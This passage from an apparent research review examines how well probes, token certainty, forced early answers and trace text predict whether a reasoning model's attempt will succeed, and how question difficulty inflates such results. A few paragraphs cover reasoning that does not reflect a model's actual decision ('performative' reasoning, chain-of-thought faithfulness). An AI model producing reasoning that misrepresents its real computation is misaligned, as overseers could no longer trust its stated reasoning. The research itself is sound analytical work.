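| Mistral, Chinese school exercises | 67.1 | 68.0 | 67.8 | 67.6 | 71.4 | 65.5 |

For Llama on olympiad problems, the whole solution was no more useful for predicting success than the question alone. Afzal and colleagues suggest that the model encodes the important information early. As evidence, they found that Llama's hidden states partway through a solution were more similar to its final ones on the olympiad and school problems than on the algebra problems, where later steps improved prediction more.

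Some of the flatness may come from the method. The researchers chose the layer that worked best before the first token and used it at all later points, which favours predictions made at the start. They also limited solutions to 512 tokens. Llama's olympiad solutions averaged 402 tokens, so many must have reached or come close to the limit, and it may be possible to predict from the question alone that a solution will be too long. On the algebra problems, the drops of 8 to 10 points at 10% of the way through the solution are too large to be mostly noise, given 1,000 test solutions. The prefix still contains the whole question at that point, so the hidden state of a token early in the solution must be a poorer summary of the question than the state at the question's end.

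Llama had not already worked out its answer either. When Afzal and colleagues stopped it halfway through 100 olympiad solutions and told it to answer immediately, only 28 answers matched its final answer. When they stopped it 99% of the way through, 57 matched. The probe was about as accurate at the halfway point as it ever became, so it was apparently predicting success before Llama had settled on an answer.

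*Temporal Predictors of Outcome in Reasoning Language Models* (David, 2025) set its checkpoints by token count rather than by percentage of the trace, so they don't reveal the trace's final length. The main model, Qwen3-8B, solved 85.1% of 750 easy MATH problems and 32.1% of 750 hard ones. After four tokens of reasoning, a linear probe on the average hidden state of the last four tokens predicted success with an AUROC of 0.84. Combining the trace's length with the model's uncertainty about the next token gave at most 0.59 after eight tokens.

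The split between easy and hard problems accounts for part of this. Predicting success only from whether a problem was easy or hard would give an AUROC of 0.77. After four tokens, the probe's AUROC was 0.77 within the easy group and 0.72 within the hard group. By 32 tokens, these had risen to 0.84 and 0.76. Here too, traces were limited to 512 tokens, and 566 reached that limit, while about 620 failed. Many of the failures may have run out of tokens, in which case the probe was partly predicting length.

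In *Geometric Signatures of Reasoning*, Masoomi, Bazzaz and colleagues (2026) sampled three attempts per problem from each of three Qwen2.5 models at temperature 0.7. They used 86 MATH problems, half from the easiest level and half from the hardest. Their predictor compresses each hidden state to 15 numbers, then describes the path of these states so far: its first and last points, its average position and spread, and the average and variation of its speed. They kept all attempts at the same problem together in either the training data or the test data.

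| Model size | AUROC at 64 tokens | AUROC on finished traces | AUROC of the easy/hard label alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 billion | 0.88 | 0.88 | 0.78 |
| 1.5 billion | 0.80 | 0.85 | 0.84 |
| 7 billion | 0.84 | 0.90 | 0.80 |

The last column is calculated from the accuracies they report for easy and hard problems. Their own baselines were other ways of scoring hidden states and uncertainty, including one that measures how spread out the hidden states are. A fifth of the way through the trace, this baseline scored 0.81 and 0.89 on the two models compared, while their method scored 0.82 and 0.90. The path's geometry therefore adds little at that stage, although it has a clearer advantage on finished traces from the largest model.

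Each test set contains only about 17 of the 86 problems, so differences of a few hundredths mean little, but the signal is clearly present at 64 tokens.

### At intermediate answers

Reasoning models often reach an answer, write "wait" or "let me double-check", and continue. In *Reasoning Models Know When They're Right*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2025) used these words to split traces into chunks that each contain an answer to the problem. They used Gemini 2.0 Flash to find each answer and compare it with the answer key. They then trained a probe to predict, from the hidden state at the end of each chunk, whether that chunk's answer was correct, rather than whether the whole trace succeeded.

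The tests covered six reasoning models with 1.5 to 70 billion parameters, on three mathematics benchmarks and one logic puzzle benchmark. For an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, the AUROC was 0.82 on GSM8K, 0.84 on MATH, 0.80 on AIME and 0.67 on the logic puzzles. The highest AUROC was above 0.9, for a 32-billion-parameter model on AIME, but that test had only 104 intermediate answers to 25 problems.

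The probes were also well calibrated on the kind of problem they were trained on. Expected calibration error was at most 0.10 for 21 of the 24 combinations of model and dataset, and never above 0.14. Calibration was much worse on harder problems. A Llama probe trained on MATH and tested on AIME still had an AUROC of 0.76, but its calibration error rose to 0.28. A probe trained on logic puzzles ranked AIME answers as well as one trained on AIME (AUROC of 0.81 against 0.80), but had a calibration error of 0.31. Its ranking would be useful for choosing among answers even though its probabilities would be badly misleading.

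Zhang, Chen and colleagues then tried to predict whether the model's next intermediate answer would be correct before the model had written it. Accuracy was about 65% a tenth of the way through a chunk, 69% halfway and 74% at the 95% mark, compared with a peak of 79%. Most of the improvement came at the beginning and just before the answer. These accuracies are hard to interpret because about 77% of the intermediate answers in this dataset were correct, so always predicting "correct" would nearly match the peak. The AUROC also rose over the chunk, which is better evidence that the hidden states become more informative.

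The probe's most practical use was to stop reasoning early. On MATH, the Llama model scored 88.6% when it always finished reasoning. Stopping at the first answer with a forecast above 0.85 used 24% fewer tokens and scored 88.2%. A threshold of 0.9 left accuracy unchanged and used 19% fewer tokens. With a similar number of tokens, stopping after a fixed number of answers scored 82.5%, while using the probe with a threshold of 0.8 scored 87.4%. *ChainSearch (2026)* warns that the models may have seen MATH problems in training, so an early-exit probe could be partly recognising memorised answers.

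A probe at an intermediate answer has an easier task than one at an arbitrary early token. The answer is already right or wrong, so later sampling can't change the label. This removes the error due to random sampling, which is largest at an early token with a continuation value near 0.5. By the time it reaches an answer, the model has also finished a line of reasoning, which it hasn't done at token 64, and its hidden state may reflect whether a calculation worked out or two methods agreed.

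The correctness of the current answer differs from the continuation value, but the two are close when the answer is right. *Conserved Verdicts, Drifting Commitments (2026)* examined 379 points where a 1.5-billion-parameter model would have answered correctly if stopped. The model continued four times from each point. All four continuations kept the right answer in 348 cases, and continuing lowered accuracy by 3.6 percentage points on average. A wrong answer is much less informative about the final outcome, because the model may still correct it. If a probe trained on the current answer's correctness reads "probably wrong", the operator should let the model continue, whereas the same reading from a probe trained on final outcomes might be a reason to stop.

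### How far ahead hidden states look

Xu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *How Far Ahead Do LLMs Plan?*, found little sign that models have already planned their solutions when they start reasoning. Such a plan might have explained how hidden states could contain a forecast of success after four tokens. They trained small networks that took a hidden state and predicted the final answer, the next eight tokens and the total length of the reasoning. They covered 12 tasks with two models, Qwen3-32B and a 7-billion-parameter model that they had trained on those tasks.

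In one task, Parity, models determine whether a digit appears an even or odd number of times in a sequence. They go through the sequence and keep count. The table shows the probability that the answer probe assigned to the correct answer near the end of this count. Guessing would give 0.5.

| Digits still to count | 7-billion-parameter model | Qwen3-32B |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.51 | 0.52 |
| 1 | 0.51 | 0.51 |
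| 0 | 0.97 | 0.94 |

When the model has one digit left to count, it already has the running count, and the last digit is in the question. Yet the answer can be read from the hidden states only after the model has counted that digit. Predictions of later tokens were also less accurate the further ahead those tokens were. Predictions of total length were unreliable on most tasks. The exceptions were mainly tasks like Parity, where the size of the input determines the length.

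The probe could read the answer earlier on questions of knowledge and common sense. But on almost all tasks, this early reading was less accurate than asking the model to answer without reasoning, which suggests that the probe was picking up a rough first guess. Xu and colleagues used the probe to skip reasoning when it was confident within the first five tokens. Qwen3-32B skipped reasoning on 16.2% of commonsense questions with almost no loss of accuracy, but on only 2.8% of questions across all tasks. *Tracing Knowledge and Reasoning in LLMs (2026)* similarly found that, before generation, a linear probe could recover the correct option on two knowledge benchmarks, but not reliably on reasoning benchmarks.

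These results are compatible with early forecasts of success, because predicting whether the model will be right doesn't require knowing its answer. If a model solves 97% of Parity problems, a forecast of 0.97 for each problem is well calibrated, even though nobody can yet read "even" or "odd" from the model's hidden states. The results do count against the idea that early forecasts work because the model has already solved the problem internally. The forecasts more likely rely on information about how hard the problem is for that model.

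An answer can also become readable shortly before the end because the model is about to write it. Han, Kim and Jeon (2026), in *When Answer Decodability Is Not a Decision*, tested this on synthetic puzzles in which a model considers several named candidates, using only traces that ended correctly. Sixteen tokens before Qwen3.5-4B first wrote the final answer in its conclusion, a probe identified it 18% of the time, no better than guessing. Accuracy rose to 39% four tokens before and 86% one token before.

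They then looked at the token just before the model first named a wrong candidate, using only cases where it hadn't yet named the right one. One probe identified the next candidate named 97% of the time. Another, trained on the same hidden states to identify the final answer, was right only 22% of the time, compared with 19% for guessing. The hidden state seemed to contain the next name rather than a decision about the answer. Llama-3.1-8B showed the same pattern.

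This doesn't hold everywhere. When Qwen3-8B reasoned about general-knowledge questions from MMLU, a probe that could read all the hidden states up to that point recovered the final answer much better than it recovered the next candidate. The model, task and type of probe all changed, so Han and colleagues can't say which one made the difference. Perhaps knowledge questions allow an early guess, as Xu and colleagues found, while the puzzles have to be worked out.

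*Why2Speak (2026)* studies a model that reasons before deciding whether to act or abstain. For the first three quarters of the reasoning, a probe for the decision had an AUROC of 0.64 to 0.68, about the same as a text-only baseline (0.63). At the end it reached 0.976, but by then the hidden states may contain information copied from the explanation the model has just written. Similarly, some of the improvement that Zhang, Chen and colleagues found just before an intermediate answer may come from the answer entering the hidden state as the model prepares to write it.

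### Whether the model uses the information

These probe studies are evidence that the hidden states contain information about success. They don't show that the model uses this information, or that the information is about the particular attempt. To find out whether the model uses it, researchers need to change the hidden states and observe what the model does.

The transplant experiment in *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* comes closest to reading future success from hidden states. It transplanted hidden states into runs without reasoning and counted a state as successful if the run then produced the right answer. On new questions, a probe distinguished successful states from unsuccessful ones with an average AUROC over 25 tasks of 0.84 for LLaMA 3.1 8B and 0.80 for Qwen 2.5 7B.

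The experiment then tried to change the model's answer. For each question, it subtracted half the average of the unsuccessful states from the average of the successful ones. It then rotated the question's last hidden state to point in the resulting direction and let the model answer without being asked to reason.

| Setting | LLaMA 3.1 8B | Qwen 2.5 7B |
|---|---|---|
| Direct answer | 46% | 52% |
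| Written reasoning | 69% | 77% |
| Direct answer, rotated towards the question's own direction | 85% | 86% |
| Direct answer, rotated towards the average direction for the task | 46% | 50% |
| Direct answer, rotated towards the question's unsuccessful states | 9% | 16% |

The model clearly responds to the contents of these states. The rotation also produced right answers to most of the questions that the model had gotten wrong both with and without reasoning, so some traces that ended in wrong answers must have contained useful information that the model didn't use successfully.

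This method can't solve new problems, because finding a question's direction requires its correct answer. Using the average direction for a task made no difference, so the experiment found no general "success" direction that improves reasoning. The useful part was specific to each question and may often have been the answer itself. The transplanted states came from late layers, which must prepare the next token, so a state taken just before the right answer appears in the trace could pass that answer on. Such a state would contain information about an answer, as in the work of Han and colleagues, rather than a forecast of success.

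Evidence that models use a forecast of their own success is weaker. Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues found that when models replied "I don't know", the question's hidden state tended to lie at the lowest end of their scale. The models may be using the forecast to decide whether to answer, but an unfamiliar question could also cause both the low position and the reply. Zhang, Chen and colleagues, by contrast, found that their models kept reasoning after the probe was confident in an answer, which they take as a sign that the models don't use this information efficiently. However, a model that does use it could behave the same way if its training rewarded double-checking. *ChainSearch* criticises early-exit research for not steering the hidden states to test whether models use this information.

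Testing whether the information in the hidden states concerns a particular attempt requires several attempts at the same problem, some successful and some not. The studies by Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues, Afzal and colleagues, and David can't test this because each model ran at temperature 0 and produced only one trace per problem. Masoomi and colleagues had three attempts per problem, but on most problems all three had the same outcome, and the team treats its results within individual problems as descriptive only.

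## Token certainty, early answers and the text of the trace

People who use a model through a company's website or programming interface usually can't see its hidden states, though they may see its token probabilities or the text of its reasoning. Signals based on these take fewer resources than probes and are more widely available, but none measures the continuation value directly.

### Certainty about the next token

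Token certainty is how strongly a model favours some next tokens over others. One measure is entropy, −Σ p log p over the possible tokens, which is 0 when a single token has all the probability. Another is the logit gap, the difference between two tokens' logits, which are the raw scores that a model converts into probabilities. This gap equals the logarithm of the ratio of the two tokens' probabilities.

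| Probabilities | Entropy | Logit gap |
|---|---|---|
| 0.80, 0.15, 0.05 | 0.61 | 2.77 |
| 0.49, 0.49, 0.02 | 0.78 | 3.20 |
| 0.34, 0.33, 0.33 | 1.10 | 0.03 |

More certainty usually means lower entropy and a larger gap, but the measures can disagree, as in the first two rows. The even split in the second row raises the entropy, while the very unlikely third token widens the gap.

Neither number measures whether the answer is right. A model that keeps making the same pointless substitution in an equation may be nearly certain of every token and still have almost no chance of success. Certainty also depends on the kind of text. Zhou, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Certainty Is Not Just Correctness*, found that models were more certain of punctuation, digits and mathematical symbols than of words, and more certain of the later pieces of a word than of its first piece. A trace full of formulas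 will therefore tend to score higher, whether or not the formulas are right.

One study tested five open models on the AIME competition problems of 2024 and 2025 and the science questions of GPQA Diamond. It scored each attempt by the average logit gap between the most likely token and the twentieth most likely. A correct attempt scored higher than an incorrect attempt at a different question 80.1% of the time. When both attempts were at the same question, this fell to 58.3%, not far above the 50% expected from guessing. With every question weighted equally, the within-question AUROC was 0.67 for Qwen3-8B but only 0.53 for GPT-OSS-20B. Entropy did worse than the logit gap, with an average AUROC of 0.53 against 0.62.

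Certainty is even less useful for comparing unfinished attempts. Certainty over the first 1,000 tokens predicts which questions the model tends to get right about as well as certainty over longer stretches does. But over short prefixes, it hardly distinguishes correct from incorrect attempts at the same question. The difference between them is concentrated near the end, and even certainty over the final answer's tokens reaches only 0.63. Zhou and colleagues therefore use early certainty only to decide how many attempts to sample.

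Grünefeld, Højer and colleagues (2026) got a more encouraging result by tracking how uncertainty changes along a trace. They tested five models on grade-school mathematics (GSM8K) and logic problems (ProntoQA). Uncertainty fell more steeply in correct traces, and predicting correctness from the uncertainty profile gave an AUROC of up to 0.807, or 0.801 with only the first few hundred tokens. However, GSM8K solutions are often only a few hundred tokens long, so this may not be very early. The early signal could also come largely from the question, as it did in Zhou and colleagues' study.

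### Forcing an early answer

A more direct approach is to make the model answer before it finishes reasoning. A program cuts the trace after some number of tokens, adds text that ends the reasoning and asks for an answer, and records the probability of each option. This takes one generated token on a multiple-choice question. By comparison, Gonzàlez I Català and colleagues ran 16 rollouts at each checkpoint to estimate which answers the model might reach.

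Forced answers began as a test of whether a model's written reasoning affects its answer. In *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, Lanham, Chen and colleagues (2023) cut short traces from a 175-billion-parameter model after each sentence and checked whether the model's answer at that point matched its answer after the full trace. The reasoning changed the answer less than 10% of the time on three sets of fairly easy science questions and more than 60% of the time on algebra word problems. On a set of logic questions, it changed the answer more often than on any other task except algebra, but raised accuracy by only one percentage point.

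*Reasoning Theater* (Boppana, Ma and colleagues, 2026) compared three ways to predict the final answers of two reasoning models, DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-OSS-120B. The methods were forcing the model to answer early, training a probe on the hidden states of the whole prefix, and having another language model read the text and report which answer, if any, the trace had reached. On MMLU-Redux, a set of mostly factual questions, forced answers and the probe were accurate almost from the start, well before the text revealed an answer. On GPQA Diamond, all three methods started near chance and improved gradually.

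On one factual question, the probe was over 90% confident of the answer before DeepSeek-R1 had written anything. The model then wrote that it needed to recall the term and went through all four options three times, but the probe's confidence did not change. Boppana and colleagues call such reasoning performative.

All three methods predicted the model's own answer, whether or not it was correct. The probe's confidence was also well calibrated, but a 95% forecast that the model will answer B does not mean that B has a 95% chance of being correct.

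### Settled but wrong, or not ready to answer

Suppose the correct option is C, and consider two models partway through their reasoning.

| | Settled but wrong | Not ready to answer |
|---|---|---|
| Most likely answer if forced now | B, at 0.98 | C, at 0.28 |
| Probability of C if forced now | 0.01 | 0.28 |
| Probability of C if the model continues | 0.02 | 0.95 |

The first model has made a mistake that it will probably never correct, while the second is halfway through a long calculation that it nearly always gets right. An operator who forecasts success from the confidence of the forced answer would expect the first run to succeed and the second to fail.

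Let f_t be the probability of the correct answer if the model has to answer at token t, and let T be the end of the trace. The continuation value is then

V_t = E[f_T | s_t],

the average of what f will be when the reasoning ends. The forced answer gives the right value only if the remaining reasoning isn't expected to change f. An operator without the answer key doesn't even know f_t, only how confident the model is in whichever answer it favours.

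In *Probing the Trajectories of Reasoning Traces in Large Language Models*, Ballon, Verbeken and colleagues (2026) forced five open models to answer at every tenth of their reasoning traces. On GPQA Diamond, accuracy was 31% to 42% with no reasoning and 49% to 73% with the full trace. The continuation value has no expected drift, so its average before the first token equals the final accuracy. Forced answers at the start therefore understated the chance of success by 18 to 33 percentage points across GPQA Diamond and a second benchmark, MMLU-Pro.

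The gain came from the content of the reasoning. When Ballon and colleagues replaced the traces with random tokens of the same length, accuracy changed by at most about 4 points. Traces from other questions mostly lowered accuracy, and shuffling the original trace's tokens left a gain of at most 11 points.

They also took partial traces whose forced answer was wrong and gave them to another, usually stronger, model. With the first fifth of a GPQA trace, the second model was right 21% to 34% of the time when it had to answer immediately, and 43% to 68% when it could keep reasoning. With the first four fifths, the ranges were 16% to 25% and 26% to 50%. These results show that a wrong forced answer can come from a prefix with a good chance of success, as in the base-16 problem from *Thought Anchors*, though they don't measure the first model's own chances of recovery.

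Interrupting a model can also make its answer worse. *Broken Chains* (2026), which gave models limited token budgets on AIME problems, reports that Gemini solved 67% with no reasoning but only 17% with truncated reasoning. Formatting can also affect the answer. In 27% of its traces, Qwen3-8B had already written the LaTeX command that puts a box around an answer, and Ballon and colleagues found that this biased its forced answers towards "A".

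Models also seem to settle on wrong answers often. In Ballon and colleagues' experiments, confidence rose along the trace for wrong answers as well as right ones, and on MMLU-Pro it became less useful for telling them apart. On 7% to 11% of the GPQA questions, the model was right with no reasoning and wrong after the full trace. High confidence also doesn't always mean an answer is settled. In a question about Python, Boppana and colleagues' probe gave 90% confidence to an answer that applied to an older version. At step 38, DeepSeek-R1 identified the version difference and corrected its answer.

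An early answer is more informative about whether further reasoning will change the result than about whether the result is correct, so a settled answer can justify stopping but not trusting the answer. In *Adaptive Entropy-Sparing for Efficient Reasoning* (2026), removing the last segment of each trace saved 26.8% of the tokens and lowered accuracy only from 92.8% to 92.6%. The effect of shortening traces depends on the questions, though. *Truncated Reasoning Under a Budget* (2026) had models answer after reading parts of other models' traces, and on GPQA Diamond the later parts could be much more useful than the early ones.

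### Backtracking

The text of a trace often shows a model questioning or abandoning its earlier work. In *The Shape of Overthinking*, Rezazadeh and Gholami Davoodi (2026) studied this in 6,000 traces from Qwen3-8B, 100 for each of the 60 AIME problems from 2024 and 2025. They had the same model score how strongly each line backtracked, from 0 to 100. Lines that scored above a chosen threshold counted as events, and events no more than 500 words apart formed a burst. For example, if events occur at words 1,000, 1,300, 1,700 and 4,000, the first three form a burst and the last is isolated.

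At moderate thresholds on the 2024 problems, the first change of mind typically came after about 2,000 words in correct traces and 3,000 in wrong ones, so an early change wasn't a bad sign. But wrong traces had more bursts of at least two changes, averaging 4.8 compared with 1.9 in correct traces.

Length probably explains much of that difference. The median wrong trace had 14,898 words and the median correct one had 5,752, so both groups had roughly one burst per 3,000 words. The clearest difference that length doesn't explain is in the last twentieth of the trace, where 21% to 25% of lines in wrong traces were events, compared with 4% to 5% in correct ones. But nobody can locate the last twentieth until the trace has ended, and in that part of a correct trace the model may just be writing up its answer.

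Rezazadeh and Gholami Davoodi also built a predictor that uses only the prefix. At each checkpoint it flags traces that seem likely to fail. They compared the accuracy of the traces left after removing the flagged ones with the accuracy of those left by a cruder rule, which drops every trace longer than the checkpoint. Without filtering, accuracy was 73.2% for 2024 and 64.5% for 2025.

| Checkpoint | Flagged, 2024 / 2025 | Accuracy of the rest | Accuracy with the length rule |
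|---|---|---|---|
| 2,000 words | 21.7% / 27.0% | 73.5% / 64.5% | 10.0% / 6.7% |
| 5,000 words | 64.6% / 49.1% | 68.2% / 60.2% | 45.7% / 35.9% |
| 8,000 words | 42.7% / 45.2% | 73.9% / 64.1% | 71.9% / 54.4% |
| 12,000 words | 26.8% / 35.0% | 79.4% / 69.3% | 80.6% / 71.7% |

The early results, which the paper describes as large gains, are measured against the length rule, a very weak baseline at that stage. Compared with no filter, the predictor made almost no difference at 2,000 words. At 5,000 words it made results worse, because the traces it flagged were more often correct than the ones it kept. It helped at 12,000 words, but by then most correct traces had already finished and the length rule worked slightly better. These results give little reason to use bursts as an early warning, although bursts do help distinguish wrong traces from correct ones once the traces are finished. Wrong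 traces also had more bursts in all eleven other combinations of model and dataset.

### Expressions of confidence and doubt

Reasoning models also write phrases such as "I think it's correct" or "I'm not 100% sure". Zhang, Fu and colleagues (2025), in *Stop Before You Fail*, listed confident and doubtful phrases for four models and counted them in traces on competition mathematics. The final answer was always wrong when doubtful phrases were more common, and right 80% to 98% of the time when confident phrases were more common.

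To predict failure earlier, they divided each trace into stages, often 50, and calculated the share of stages so far in which doubt was more frequent than confidence. If the share exceeded a threshold, they predicted failure. For GPT-OSS-20B, these predictions were already accurate 2% of the way through the reasoning.

However, the stages are percentages of the final length, which is unknown during a run. The phrases may also partly predict which runs will be too long. With a limit of 4,096 tokens, 97% to 100% of the wrong runs reached it. Confident statements are most common near the end of the reasoning, so a run that stops before then is likely to contain fewer of them. Zhang, Fu and colleagues also acknowledge that their signals may partly reflect the question's difficulty.

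It is disputed whether expressions of doubt reflect real uncertainty. Boppana and colleagues found that in DeepSeek-R1's traces on factual questions, backtracking, reconsideration and sudden realisations made up 2.0% of steps in traces where their probe was confident throughout, compared with 4.5% in other traces. This suggests that the words carry some information, although they didn't reliably coincide with changes in the probe's confidence. *Beyond the Commitment Boundary* (2026) found that gpt-oss-20b often wrote hedging and rechecking language after its answer was settled, when the remaining text had little effect on that answer. Even real uncertainty about which answer to give doesn't imply a low chance of success, since a model may express doubt just before it finds and fixes a mistake.

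### Detectors that read finished traces

Hallucination detectors estimate whether a finished response is wrong, often by comparing several responses to the same question. In *Sanity Checks for Long-Form Hallucination Detection*, Zollicoffer, Vu and colleagues (2026) tested whether such detectors depend on the reasoning or on the final answer. In one test, they replaced the final answer in each trace with the correct one. In another, they deleted the lines that announced the answer. Both tests left the rest of the reasoning unchanged. They kept the original labels, so a detector that depends on the reasoning should still work after either change.

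The performance of many detectors changed when the final answer was altered or removed. For Gemma-3-27B on a task of tracking swapped objects, the detector RACE had an AUROC of 0.76 with the corrected answer and 0.55 with the answer removed. On GPQA Diamond, the figures were 0.24 and 0.59. A detector that only checks whether answers match fell to exactly 0.50 when every answer was replaced with the same one. This is expected of a detector designed to compare answers, but it means the detector can't judge a trace before an answer exists. When Zollicoffer and colleagues revealed traces one step at a time, this detector and RACE responded most strongly when the final answer appeared.

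The proposed alternative, TRACT, ignores the lines that state the answer. It samples ten traces and combines simple features such as the number of question marks, the trend in hedging words, variation in step length, and how much vocabulary the traces share. With the answer lines deleted, its AUROC on GPQA Diamond ranged from 0.57 to 0.79 across five models, higher than any other detector tested. On the object-tracking task it ranged from 0.45 to 0.84. This is evidence that the reasoning text contains information about success apart from the stated answer.

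TRACT can't score an attempt in progress because several of its features depend on the midpoint, end or number of steps of each trace. It also combines all ten traces into a single score, so it can identify a question that is hard for the model but not which of the ten attempts will succeed.

### How far through the trace

Many of these signatures would be easier to use if an operator knew how far a model was through its trace. Raaschou-Jensen, Fierro and Søgaard (2025), in *Real-Time Progress Prediction in Reasoning Language Models*, tried to estimate this from hidden states. They collected one trace for each of about 25,000 mathematics problems from three small models and trained linear probes to predict which tenth of the trace a token belonged to, so random guessing would be right 10% of the time. The table shows results for a middle layer.

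| Model | Correct tenth, traces up to 16,000 tokens | Correct tenth, longer traces | Average error, in tenths |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepScaleR-1.5B | 30.7% | 13.1% | 1.6, rising to 3.0 |
| Qwen3-0.6B | 30.1% | 25.2% | 1.4, rising to 1.6 |
| Qwen3-4B | 35.9% | 21.2% | 1.1, rising to 2.0 |

The probes had trained only on the shorter traces, which may explain part of the decline. They may also have learned mainly how many tokens the model had written and how long its traces usually are. To test this, Raaschou-Jensen and colleagues compared the probes with estimates that divide the current position by a typical trace length. For Qwen3-0.6B on shorter benchmark traces, the best probe was off by 19 percentage points on average, compared with 23 to 24 for the simple estimates.

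They also fine-tuned the models to write a progress percentage as they reasoned. The best version, based on Qwen3-4B, had an average error of 16 points on mathematics problems. Some error is unavoidable because the length of the rest of the trace is random. But when they sampled eight continuations from the same prefix, Qwen3-4B's true progress varied by only 2.7 points on average, so better estimates should be possible.

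A trace can be 95% complete and about to give the wrong answer, so an estimate of progress doesn't measure the chance of success. It could still make other signatures usable during a run, but an average error of 16 points is far too large to locate the last 5% of a trace, where backtracking was most informative. The estimates also get worse on long traces, which are the most likely to fail.

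## The difficulty of the problem and the fate of the attempt

Probes can predict success from the first few tokens of a trace with AUROCs above 0.8, which suggests that the outcome of an attempt is detectable almost from the start. A high AUROC means that successful attempts usually score higher than failed ones. The scores depend only on the prefix, so the prefix must contain something that distinguishes the two groups. Since the model has barely begun, the attempt must already have been heading for success or failure.

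The last step doesn't follow, because the prefix also includes the problem. If the model finds some problems much harder than others, a predictor can get a high AUROC just by telling hard problems from easy ones. That would help an operator decide which problems to attempt. But a predictor that relied only on difficulty would give two attempts at the same problem the same score, even if one was going to succeed and the other fail.

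### Pairs from one problem and pairs from two

AUROC is an average over pairs of one success and one failure. Let λ be the share of these pairs in which both attempts are at the same problem. Then

pooled AUROC = λ × within-problem AUROC + (1 − λ) × between-problem AUROC.

If a predictor's score depends only on the problem, every pair of attempts at the same problem is tied, so its within-problem AUROC is exactly 0.5. Its pooled AUROC can still be high. Bulut derives this for mathematics problems, and Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues apply the same formula to agents.

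Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues give an example in which an agent attempted two software tasks ten times each, solving one nine times and the other once. Suppose a predictor ignores the content of each run and scores it by its task's success rate, 0.9 or 0.1. The ten successes and ten failures form 100 pairs of one success and one failure.

| Success at | Failure at | Pairs | In the right order (ties count as half) |
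|---|---|---|---|
| easier task | harder task | 81 | 81 |
| harder task | easier task | 1 | 0 |
| easier task | easier task | 9 | 4.5 |
| harder task | harder task | 9 | 4.5 |

The pooled AUROC is 0.90, although the predictor has no idea which run of either task will succeed.

Here λ is 0.18, but it shrinks as the number of problems grows. If half the problems have a success rate of 0.9 and half have 0.1, then λ = 0.36/n for n problems, however many attempts the model makes at each. With 500 problems, λ is about 0.07%, close to its value in one of the agent data sets, which also has 500 tasks. If a predictor went from guessing to ranking every pair of attempts at the same problem correctly, and changed in no other way, its pooled AUROC would rise by less than 0.0004.

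In practice, better information about an attempt would also help a predictor compare it with attempts at other problems, and so would raise pooled AUROC. But pooled AUROC can't show where a predictor's performance comes from. In the study of token certainty by Zhou and colleagues, 99% of the pairs were attempts at different questions, so the pooled AUROC of 0.799 did not show how poorly certainty separated attempts at the same question.

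Many probe studies have only one attempt per problem, so they have no pairs of attempts at the same problem. Researchers can instead compare the probe with a *question-only baseline*, which uses the problem but nothing from the current attempt. The best possible baseline would score each problem by the model's true success rate on it, so a probe that beats it must be using something from the attempt. Researchers can also collect many attempts at each problem and measure the within-problem AUROC directly.

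### A null result with a wide interval

Bulut fixed the rules in advance and tried the first remedy on the 89 problems and two small models of the restart experiment. The question-only baseline used the problem's official difficulty level, its topic, five simple counts from its text and the name of the model. A second predictor used the same information plus fifteen measurements from the first 512 tokens of the trace, such as the model's uncertainty about the next token and how much its hidden states changed. Both predicted whether a run of up to 16,384 tokens would succeed.

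On the 17 test problems, adding the early measurements raised the baseline's AUROC from 0.83 to 0.85 (95% confidence interval for the change: −0.05 to +0.17). In a second test, on whether the model could solve the problem from scratch within 4,096 tokens, adding them lowered the AUROC from 0.88 to 0.78 (interval for the change: −0.21 to +0.03). Bulut had required an interval that excluded zero, so neither result counted as an improvement.

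This is weak evidence that early measurements are useless. An improvement of 0.17 would have taken the first AUROC from 0.83 to almost 1, so the result is compatible with anything from a slightly worse forecast to a nearly perfect one. The test had only 33 runs. Removing the difficulty level from the baseline raised its AUROC from 0.83 to 0.91, which shows how much chance can matter in a sample this small. For Gemma-4, the baseline already ranked all 16 runs correctly, so the measurements could not improve on it. The fifteen measurements are also cruder than a probe that reads the hidden states directly.

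### Forecasts that ignore the trace

Bulut also measured how well a predictor could perform without any information from the trace. It scored each of 192,315 public DeepSeek-R1 traces, which covered 91,573 problems, by the success rate of the other attempts at the same problem. For 92% of the problems there was only one other attempt, so the predictor in effect predicted that both would have the same outcome. Its pooled AUROC was 0.873. The same method reached 0.917 on 64 science questions from GPQA Diamond, with 256 attempts at each by Llama-3.3-70B.

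Published probes have AUROCs between 0.79 and 0.95, and this crude predictor falls within that range. This doesn't show that those probes measure only difficulty, because AUROC depends on how much the problems vary in difficulty, and the probe studies used other models and problems. But an AUROC of 0.87 is not, on its own, evidence that a predictor has learned anything about the attempt.

(The within-problem AUROC of this predictor is 0, not 0.5. If a model solves a problem nine times in ten, each success has eight successes among the other nine attempts, while the failure has nine. The failure therefore always scores higher. This comes from leaving out the attempt's own result and has nothing to do with its reasoning.)

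### The four-token probe, rebuilt

The most informative of these tests used a data set with 256 attempts by R1-Distill-Qwen-7B at each of 128 MATH problems. Bulut ran the traces back through a compressed copy of the model to recover the hidden states, then trained a probe modelled on David's. David's probe had reached an AUROC of 0.84 after four tokens, with one trace per problem. Bulut's probe reached 0.849 when tested on attempts at all the problems together.

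Bulut ran the within-problem test on the 22 problems with enough successes and failures to compare. The AUROC was 0.496, with an interval of 0.466 to 0.527. In a later check, Bulut subtracted each problem's average hidden state before training a second probe, so that the probe couldn't learn to recognise the problems.

| Tokens of reasoning | Pooled | Within problem | Within problem, second probe |
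|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.849 | 0.496 | 0.490 |
| 8 | 0.678 | 0.481 | 0.526 |
| 16 | 0.586 | 0.495 | 0.486 |
| 32 | 0.561 | 0.525 | 0.556 |
| 128 | 0.548 | 0.515 | 0.524 |
| 512 | 0.547 | 0.497 | 0.521 |

The second probe detected a slight signal from about 32 tokens on, while the pooled AUROC fell almost to chance within 16 tokens. Bulut suggests that the latest hidden state reflects the question at first, but less so as the model writes more. Afzal and colleagues had seen a similar drop a tenth of the way through algebra solutions.

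This is good evidence that a probe like David's can get its whole AUROC from the problem. It isn't an exact replication, though. The AUROC of David's probe rose between 4 and 32 tokens, even among problems of similar difficulty, while the rebuilt probe's fell. David also used a different model and a short token limit, which may have made some failures easier to predict.

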